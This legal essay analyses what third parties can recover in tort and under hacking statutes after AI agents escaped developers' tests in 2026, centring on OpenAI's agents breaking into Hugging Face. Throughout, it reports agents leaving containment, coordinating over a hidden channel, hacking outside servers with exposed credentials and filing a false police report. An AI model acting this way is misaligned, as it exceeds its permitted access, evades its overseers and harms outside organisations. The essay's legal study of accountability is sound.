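# Legal recourse for third parties harmed by an AI developer's escaped agent

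## The 2026 incidents and what a victim without a contract can ask for

An escaped agent is an AI system that, acting by itself, gains access to outside computers its developer did not mean it to reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported intrusions by their own models. An organisation hit in this way is usually a third party, with no contract with the developer that governs the harm, so it cannot sue for breach of contract. Its recourse depends mainly on tort law (civil wrongs, independent of contract, for which a court can order compensation), the statutes against hacking, enforcement by public authorities, and any insurance it bought beforehand. American law, especially Californian law, matters most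 so far because claimants filed the first lawsuits in San Francisco.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the keys and passwords its services use. It had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. In a fuller account dated 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, taken full control of one, obtained limited private data and gained credentials to Hugging Face's messaging platform.

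Estimates of how long the incident lasted differ, probably because they count from different starting points. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, puts the attack on Hugging Face at roughly two and a half days. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about four and a half days for the whole campaign, which began inside OpenAI's own evaluation. The state alleges that "hundreds" of agents were involved. A nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The number of agents matters less in law than the number of human burglars would, because one company ran all the agents. A victim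 does not have to work out which agent did what before deciding whom to sue.

There appears to be no public figure for how much staff time Hugging Face spent responding to the intrusion. The company thanked teams who had "responded around the clock", and the work it described takes many staff hours. Staff rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions and worked with outside forensic specialists. Hugging Face also reported that its AI tools did in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so the final cost may be lower than the scale of the attack suggests.

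The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. Neither request was a lawsuit, and the $100 million, the one large sum in circulation, is not a measure of Hugging Face's losses. A court assessing damages would start from those losses, which could be far lower.

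Accounts partly differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI said in August that an internal alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and that its investigators connected the activity on 20 July to the intrusion Hugging Face had already disclosed. California says OpenAI itself claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days after the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face published its post. The order of events between 16 and 20 July may matter at a trial. The accounts agree that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this among the main takeaways from OpenAI's own report.

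OpenAI has itself supplied some of the evidence that it ought to have known. It acknowledged that in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's report as showing that it had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had also explained that it deliberately ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. A court might think that a good reason, but it also means OpenAI knew it was relying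 on the test environment to contain a system without those filters.

### The other reported cases

An opponent can normally use a developer's published admission as evidence against the company in court, although the company chose what to include in it. An allegation in a complaint, by contrast, is one side's untested account, and California pleads its facts "based on information and belief".

Developers have admitted to several intrusions besides the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI stated in late July that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The agents used one of the four accounts as a relay and another to store data, and only read the contents of the other two. In August OpenAI added that an agent had taken control of an application run by a customer of Modal, another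 cloud platform. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report, collected the other developers' disclosures. Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a test in which a model reached the internet and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

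The remaining cases come mainly from complaints and from press reports that the complaints cite. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California's list includes RubyGems, a repository from which programmers download code written in the Ruby language; DseWiki, a German site; the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; and Australian government websites, from which the agents took data. The state also alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about entries into their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. If the last allegation is true, the victims also include individuals who have no server to defend and may not know that anything happened.

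In November, four advocacy groups cited more incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026): an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and a bypassed paywall around the State of Georgia's vote count data. The news stories behind the last two are about Anthropic's models.

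Some of the totals in the press should not be read as counts of victims. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, mentioned reports of tens of thousands of possible examples of problematic behaviour by agents. An agent can escape its restrictions without reaching anyone else's computers. In August, WIRED noted a Reuters report of further escapes at OpenAI that had apparently led to no breach of another organisation. No one can claim in tort for a near miss, because no one has suffered a loss.

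### Escapes from tests and faults in use

An agent can also do damage while a customer is using it. A firm might give an agent access to its accounts and ask it to fetch some data, and the agent might break into a supplier's server to get it. The customer in this case chose the task, granted the permissions and accepted the developer's terms. Those terms will govern much of the dispute if the customer is harmed, but an outsider such as the supplier has two possible defendants, the customer and the developer, and each has a motive to blame the other.

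When an agent escapes from the developer's own tests, there is no such intermediary. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose the evaluation, decided which safeguards to leave off, controlled the computers and was best placed to monitor what happened on them. This makes it easier to identify whose conduct is in question, but it does not make every legal theory easier to apply. Product liability law makes sellers answer for defective goods they put on the market, so it fits awkwardly here because, by OpenAI's account, the incident was caused mainly by an internal research model never intended for release. Some of the other episodes, such as the false police report, may or may not count as escapes from a developer's own tests, depending on who was running the model and for what purpose.

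### The legal terms

Contract law enforces promises between the parties who made them, while tort law imposes duties even where no one made a promise, so a third party's claim naturally falls under tort. A victim can also have a contract with the developer and still bring a tort claim. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme of trusted access to cyber tools after the July intrusion, but an agreement to use those tools would not by itself settle who pays for the harm the intrusion caused.

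The word "agent" has a different meaning in law, where it refers to someone authorised to act for another person, the principal. Principals are often liable for what their agents do. Lawyers who spoke to WIRED thought this doctrine might be relevant to AI, though the agents in it have always been human. A claimant can sue without relying on this doctrine, because a developer can be liable for its own decisions about testing and containment (the isolation, monitoring and shutdown measures meant to keep an AI agent inside its test environment). Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, also bars the developer from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

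Negligence is liability for harm that a defendant causes by failing to take reasonable care toward someone to whom it owed that care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a type of loss the law compensates. The ordinary civil standard of proof applies, so each element must be more likely than not. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm however careful it was, but the law imposes this rule only in a few areas, including abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and stay highly risky even when people carry them out with reasonable care.

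Jack Nelson, who heads information security at the software firm Ivanti and is also one of its senior lawyers, offered Tucker a comparison: if you own a tiger and put no lock on the cage, you are responsible for the missing lock. That is reasoning in negligence, under which an owner with a good lock would not be liable. American courts have generally been stricter, and the keeper of a wild animal usually has to pay for the injuries it causes even if it broke an excellent lock. One of the main disagreements about these cases is whether courts should treat the testing of hacking agents like an ordinary business risk or like keeping a tiger.

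Compensatory damages aim to put the victim back where it would have been without the wrong. For Hugging Face, they might cover repairs, outside specialists and staff hours, subject to rules about which financial losses count. Punitive damages are added to punish and deter. California allows them in tort cases only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone. Delangue's early remark that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, would not help a demand for punitive damages or a prosecution that depends on intent. It does little to weaken a negligence claim, which does not require bad intent.

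An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It governs future conduct, and a defendant who disobeys it risks penalties for contempt of court. A victim who fears a second intrusion may value an injunction highly, but it provides no compensation for the first.

All of this belongs to civil law, where the claimant decides whether to sue and keeps what it wins. A victim can also report a crime, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. They must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and for hacking offences they usually have to prove a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. As of late September the FBI had announced no investigation, according to Tucker, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models in order to commit crimes.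 Michael Zweiback, a former Justice Department official, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, another former official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company behind it. A criminal court can order a convicted defendant to repay its victims, but on this evidence a victim can't count on this happening.

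### Pending suits and available routes

By early December 2026 three civil suits over escaped agents were pending in San Francisco Superior Court, and press coverage showed no ruling in any of them. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September for an injunction against further unauthorised access. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, also seeking only an injunction, in their case to halt further AI development, as ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. California sued OpenAI on 16 November for an injunction, civil penalties, the surrender of profits and an order to end what it calls a public nuisance. OpenAI has called the first suit "completely without merit" and complains that California's appears to single it out over a problem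 that every major lab faces.

None of the claimants in the three suits is an organisation that an agent reportedly broke into, and none is seeking damages. Constantin noted that Hugging Face is not a party to the September case. No victim appears to have sued for its own losses. Ordinary explanations include the early date, the goodwill between Hugging Face and OpenAI, and undisclosed private settlements. So the question a victim most wants answered, whether a developer has to pay, is not directly before a court in any of these suits. Congress could also change the law before a court rules on that question. In testimony that Tucker quoted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it.

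US federal law and California law offer a victim the following routes, shown here in simplified form. The CFAA is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. The CDAFA is California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Subrogation is an insurer's right, after paying its customer, to sue whoever caused the loss.

| Route | Who can bring it | What they must show | What they can win |
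|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or organisation to whom the developer owed care | Lack of reasonable care that caused a loss the law recognises | Compensatory damages; punitive damages in extreme cases |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Anyone harmed by the danger that makes the activity abnormal | That the activity qualifies and caused the harm; no proof of carelessness | Compensatory damages; punitive damages only with further proof of malice, oppression or fraud |
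| CFAA | Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation | Typically intentional access without authorisation, and usually at least $5,000 of loss within a year | Compensatory damages, often for economic loss only; an injunction |
| CDAFA | The owner or lessee of the computer or data | Typically knowing access without permission, and some damage or loss | Compensatory damages and an injunction; sometimes legal fees and punitive damages |
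| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Public prosecutors; private claimants who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | An injunction and restitution, but no damages; civil penalties in public suits only |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities; private claimants only if they suffered a special injury of their own | Unreasonable interference with a right common to the public | An order to end the nuisance; damages for a specially injured private claimant |
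| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors only | Every element of the offence, beyond a reasonable doubt | Fines or imprisonment; possibly restitution to victims |
| The victim's own insurance | The policyholder, against its insurer | A loss that the policy covers | Payment up to the policy limit; the insurer may then pursue the developer by subrogation |

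## The case for ordinary negligence law

Every American state already has a law of negligence, and supporters of using it think courts can apply it to escaped agents without waiting for a legislature. The fullest defence of this view is *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. He argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and that it suits them better than the alternatives. He prefers a general duty to take reasonable care over rules designed for particular things, such as explosives or defective goods, because general-purpose AI models can do harm in so many ways. The general duty also covers internal tests, even though the developer has sold nothing.

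A careful firm can win a negligence case, which gives developers a reason to be careful. Courts can also weigh an activity's benefits. For example, testing how well a model can hack may produce information that protects the public, and the developer can't charge the public for it. Ramakrishnan objects that stricter rules lead firms to do too little of a useful activity, because they pay for all the harm it causes but receive only part of the benefit.

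Supporters do not claim that negligence law is enough on its own. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give tort law a secondary role behind safety regulation. In their view, negligence law can fill the gap until regulation arrives and should remain available afterwards.

### Duty

A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. By default, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

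If the test environment fails in a run like OpenAI's, with the usual filters off, anyone whose computers the agent can reach over the internet is at risk. That is an enormous class of people, but the danger to them is foreseeable. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable under existing law. A developer could hardly claim after that paper that nobody in the field had thought of an escape, though the example does not prove what any developer knew two years later.

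Foreseeable harm does not guarantee a duty of care. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The judges accepted that such infections were foreseeable, but they feared the consequences of so many claims. A developer could raise the same concern about an agent that can break into thousands of networks. The comparison seems weak, because employers did not start the pandemic, while a developer chooses to run its test and can call it off.

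A more serious limit is that the duty mostly excludes purely economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Ramakrishnan concedes that tort law currently offers no redress when a model enters a database without damaging it, even if the owner then spends heavily on investigation and security. He wants courts to close this gap by recognising a new duty to take care not to create agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

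### Breach and the Hand test

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same situation. A jury usually decides this, and California's standard instruction simply asks jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done. Judges and economists have a more exact version. Judge Learned Hand stated it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand test, reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L):

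B < P × L

Most precautions lower the probability of harm without removing it. P is then the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

Suppose a developer could isolate its test machines for $600,000. Doing so would cut the chance that an agent escapes and causes a $50 million loss from 4% to 1%.

- Expected loss without isolation: 0.04 × $50 million = $2.0 million
- Expected loss with isolation: 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million
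- Expected loss that isolation prevents: $2.0 million − $0.5 million = $1.5 million

Isolation costs $0.6 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected loss, so a developer that goes ahead without it is negligent. The developer would be negligent at any cost below $1.5 million. At $0.6 million, it has to pay for isolation whenever the possible loss is more than $20 million.

Warning signs matter because they change the probability of an escape. If isolation cost $2 million and the other figures stayed the same, the developer could reasonably refuse it. But suppose the developer then learned that agents in an earlier run had messaged each other and reached the internet without permission, which raised the chance of an escape from 4% to 8%. If isolation would still bring the chance down to 1%, it would prevent 7% of $50 million, or $3.5 million, in expected harm, and the developer would have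 to pay for it or cancel the test.

OpenAI had a warning of this kind in late May. Its explanation is that the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Even if that is true, it may not help much in court, because the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. Jurors could also ask why the news had not reached those leaders.

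Switching off the filters is less obviously a breach. Under the Hand test, the burden of leaving them on includes losing the measurement OpenAI ran its test to get. Isolating the test machines need not interfere with that measurement, and isolation is more valuable once the filters are off. A claimant might therefore do better to accept that OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters and argue that it should have strengthened all the safeguards around the model to compensate.

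No jury will have figures as neat as these, because there are no good estimates of how often agents escape, and the loss depends on whose computers an agent reaches. In practice, the Hand test is a way to argue about one precaution at a time.

### Custom, company policy and safety statutes

Because the numbers are usually missing, lawyers often argue about breach by comparing the defendant's conduct with an existing standard, such as industry custom. Courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Evidence of compliance helps the defence but is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand, who also wrote that judgment, held the owners liable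 because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that following industry practice does not by itself excuse an AI developer for how it builds its models. The same reasoning applies to containment. If a cheap precaution would have prevented an intrusion by OpenAI's model, OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to intrusions by other companies' models.

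Jurors can also use a company's own safety policy as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court allowed jurors to consider a defendant's internal safety rules, partly because such rules show which precautions the defendant thought feasible. If a developer's policy requires it to stop a test when an agent reaches the internet, and it continues the test anyway, jurors can hold that against it. But the policy does not set the legal standard. A developer may have been careful enough even if it fell slightly short of a demanding policy, and following a weak policy does not excuse carelessness.

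Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat breach of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, provided the legislature meant the statute to protect victims from the kind of harm that occurred. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

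The statute most likely to support a presumption of negligence is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Those risks include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which seems to describe the Hugging Face incident. But the Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. None of the reported intrusions came close to either threshold, so a court may well decide that the legislature did not have break-ins of this size in mind and refuse the presumption. A victim could still use a developer's failure to follow its framework as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

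### Factual and proximate cause

A claimant must prove that the developer was careless, that its agent did the damage, and that the damage would not have happened without the carelessness. How hard the last point is to prove depends on which failure the claimant complains of. If the developer carelessly left a route to the internet open and the agents used it, closing the route would probably have prevented the intrusion, or at least that way of carrying it out. If the complaint is that nobody followed up the warning signs in May, the claimant has to show that a proper investigation would have led the company to stop or redesign the July test, which requires a guess about what people would have decided.

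Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, thinks the requirement to prove causation will defeat many claims against AI developers. Someone who proves that a developer tested a model too little must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody fully understands how the model works. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rule when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a pharmacy mistakenly told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. No one could prove that the normal dose would have spared her. The federal appeals court still allowed a finding of causation, because the overdose had increased the chance of that sort of injury and the injury then happened.

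California's Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign saying so. Nobody saw how they died, partly because there was no lifeguard. The court therefore made the hotel prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths. A court could put the same burden on a developer that has poor records of what its agents did because it failed to monitor them. Judges make such exceptions sparingly, and they may have less sympathy for a plaintiff that is a technology company with its own logs than for a bereaved family. Hugging Face, which has a detailed log of the attack, would also need the exception less than most victims.

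Proximate cause limits liability to harm of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A company whose servers an escaped agent broke into should easily meet this requirement, because developers isolate hacking tests to prevent such break-ins.

Less direct losses are harder to recover. Suppose an agent copies some passwords and leaves them on a public site, where a criminal finds them and uses them to steal from one of the hacked company's customers. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that modern courts tend to let a third party's misconduct break the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Criminals often use leaked passwords, so the customer could argue that the theft was foreseeable, though a jury might disagree. In California, section 1714.46 weakens the excuse that the agent made its own choices.

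A claimant who proves all this may still recover only part of its loss, because California reduces damages by the claimant's own share of the fault. OpenAI's models used exposed credentials to enter four accounts. If the account owners sued, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably argue that any owner who had exposed its own credentials was partly at fault.

### The unsettled standard of care

One common objection is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care in AI development requires. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo said that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which Axios said is harder while norms about AI safety are still emerging.

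Defenders reply that courts have always had to apply negligence law to new technologies before anyone had agreed on the right precautions. Calo himself thought negligence law could push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. The reply is especially strong for escapes because many of the precautions at issue, such as isolating networks and restricting access to passwords, have been ordinary computer security for decades. A jury can decide whether someone should have acted on an alert without knowing how to make a model trustworthy.

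Courts will still need time to turn such judgments into a standard that developers can follow. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable tort claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years. Settlements compensate victims but create no precedent. The first victims to go to trial may therefore have to pay for expert evidence that will mostly help later victims.

### Unforeseeable behaviour

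A developer might also argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did. Whether this argument succeeds depends largely on how specifically the parties describe the event. OpenAI could certainly have predicted that agents built to find security flaws might find one in their own containment, though it may not have been able to predict that they would reach Hugging Face by a particular route in July.

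Abungu shows that American courts generally favour the broader description when juries consider breach. He borrows an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. On this reasoning, a developer can be careless without foreseeing which flaw its agent will exploit or whose servers it will enter.

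The duty stage is less predictable. Abungu finds that courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable, while those in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow exceptions for policy reasons. In New York and some other states, judges look closely at the facts before recognising a duty, and they may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. He imagines a hospital whose AI agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might avoid a trial by persuading the judge that no one could have anticipated this particular scheduling error.

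Abungu proposes that judges decide foreseeability by category, treating as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent. (A misaligned agent is one that pursues goals in conflict with human intentions or values.) In states that allow exceptions for policy reasons, judges would reserve them for extraordinary cases, such as those affecting national security. The developer could still argue before the jury that it took reasonable care or that the injury was too remote. Abungu relies on these later stages of the case to answer the objection that his rule would discourage innovation.

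His justification is that developers choose to make agents opaque and autonomous. They could use simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer designs that perform better, so they shouldn't benefit in court from the resulting unpredictability. This is only partly convincing, because nobody knows how to build a capable hacking agent out of decision trees, and the alternative may be to build no agent at all. When an agent escapes from a test, a claimant can make a simpler version of the argument, based on choices the developer clearly had, such as which safeguards to turn off and what to leave connected.

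The proposal would do little for the organisations hit in 2026, because it is limited to personal injury and none of them has reported any. California courts also already reason by category. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the state's Supreme Court said that a judge deciding whether a defendant owed a duty should consider whether the general type of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the type of harm in question. The proposal would matter much more if an escaped agent disabled a hospital's computers in New York and a patient died.

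### Inferring carelessness from the agent's behaviour

The developer holds most of the evidence of what it did wrong, and even it may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did. Some scholars conclude that negligence claims over AI will be long and expensive disputes about engineering. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, disagrees. "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability," she told Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

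Her argument resembles an old rule of evidence, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that someone in the warehouse was careless, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows without carelessness. Product liability law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. If a product fails in a way that sound products do not, a jury may infer that it was defective even if no expert can identify the defect.

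Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring a version of the malfunction doctrine into negligence law. A claimant who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned would be entitled to put the case to a jury. The jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence of what it did wrong, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. He suggests several possible definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety, or behaviour contrary to the developer's own specific intentions.

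Breaking into a stranger's servers would probably meet all these definitions. OpenAI intended its agents to hack during the test, but not to hack Hugging Face.

Lior and Ramakrishnan would both let a jury reason from what the system did, without examining its inner workings. Lior thinks courts can already draw this kind of inference, whereas Ramakrishnan wants a rule that claimants could rely on before they spend money on a lawsuit. He notes that courts decide whether an employer supervised its staff properly without studying the neuroscience of the employee who made the mistake.

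It is less clear how much the red-light comparison helps. We infer fault when a driver runs a red light because careful drivers seldom do. To infer fault from an escape in the same way, a jury would have to believe that agents seldom escape from careful developers. The recent disclosures by four leading companies could mean that all of them were careless, or that careful companies have escapes too. The inference is stronger when it is about the containment rather than the model, because a developer that has removed the filters expects the model to hack, and only the escape needs explaining. An older version of *res ipsa loquitur* applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this test is of little use for AI models in general, but it fits an in-house experiment well because no customer or other outsider was running the model.

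Ramakrishnan acknowledges that if claimants can win without showing what went wrong inside a company, they have less reason to find out, and the public learns less. But he expects them to keep looking, because evidence of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages. Plaintiffs in the early lawsuits over suicides and chatbots, for instance, accuse OpenAI of rushing a model's safety testing. He also thinks the doctrine would help claimants who can't find an independent expert, since many people with the necessary knowledge have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Hugging Face would need the doctrine less because OpenAI has published so much about its own mistakes, but a victim of a more secretive developer might have no case without it.

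### Harm that reasonable care would not have prevented

Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In the Hand test example above, a 1% chance of a $50 million loss remains after the developer has spent $0.6 million on isolation. If removing that risk would cost another $2 million, the developer may reasonably decline, because the extra spending would prevent only $0.5 million of expected loss. If the agent then escapes, the developer has not been negligent and the victims bear the whole $50 million.

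Weil goes further, arguing that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that the decision to go ahead can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the street. Lord Reid said that if cricket on a particular ground creates a substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all." Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take.

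Ramakrishnan believes a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended itself by saying it had no way to reduce a serious danger. He found that AI developers facing claims over a model's dangerous behaviour had all said they took reasonable precautions, and none had tried this defence.

This is a good answer for tests that no one should have run, but not for tests that were worth running. If a test produces benefits of $10 million and the remaining expected loss is $0.5 million, a reasonable developer goes ahead, and a court can't call the decision careless just because it turned out badly. Ramakrishnan accepts that some victims will get nothing. He defends this mainly by pointing to the benefits society would lose if developers had to pay for every injury, and for most of the article he sets aside what would be fair between the developer and the victim.

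That defence is weaker for internal tests than for the public release of a model, which is his main concern. A developer can't foresee everything that strangers will do with a general-purpose model it releases, but in its own test it chooses the task, controls the machines and can decide not to start. If an agent escaped from a well-run test without warning, a victim who relied on negligence would have no claim. The July intrusion may not be such a case, because OpenAI had warnings it could have acted on.

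## The case for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Supporters of strict liability would hold a developer liable even when an agent escapes from a well-run test. Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argued for this in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), eight days after OpenAI identified the agents as its own. He compares advanced AI to blasting, a standard example of an abnormally dangerous (in older language, ultrahazardous) activity. Tunnel builders need dynamite, but even when they are careful, debris sometimes lands where nobody expected it.

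Porcaro thinks advanced AI poses a risk of this sort to digital infrastructure because models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and guardrails are bound to be imperfect. His main example is OpenAI's July test. Henson (2024) had already argued in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. By October 2026 the idea was "gaining a lot of traction" (Kahn 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

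Strict liability appeals to victims because nobody has to decide what reasonable care required. Porcaro would also let the victim sue both the company hosting a model and the company using it, and collect the full amount from either. A developer testing a model on its own machines is both host and user. If it rents the machines, the victim can also sue the cloud company, which might then have to pay for harm from a test it knew nothing about.

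### Weil's proposals

After the intrusions, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) that the law should be changed to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) had already set out the main parts of his programme: strict liability, a new use of punitive damages, and compulsory insurance.

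One argument for strict liability is that negligence law requires developers only to adopt well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. Under strict liability, a company that expects to pay for every injury its model causes has a reason to look for precautions that no one has invented yet.

In negligence cases, courts also tend not to examine whether the defendant should have carried on the activity at all. A post from LawAI, a research institute, gives driving as an example. After a crash, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the benefits of driving an SUV instead of a lighter car justified the extra danger to other people. According to the post, courts will probably be equally narrow with AI companies, and will ask about their safety practices but not whether they should have built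 such a system.

Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely second-guess drivers in this way, but he thinks they would be less indulgent with AI. This is because social norms allow people to take a longer, prettier route to the shops, but don't allow a company to release a system that might do serious harm on the ground that the harm is hard to predict. He may be right about juries, but this is a prediction, and a victim would have to pay for a lawsuit to test it.

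Weil's second change would allow punitive damages for near misses, in which a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Weil argues that some disasters would be so large that no company could pay for them, so the threat of ordinary damages does little to prevent them. The July intrusion is an obvious candidate for punitive damages, because the agents took control of a server but obtained only limited private data. A jury would have to estimate how much worse the intrusion could have been, which Weil concedes is difficult. He also concedes that existing law is an obstacle, since it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and courts dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss.

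The third change would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor set aside enough capital could not deploy its system. A requirement that applied only to deployment would not cover internal tests of undeployed systems, but Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* would require insurance for training as well.

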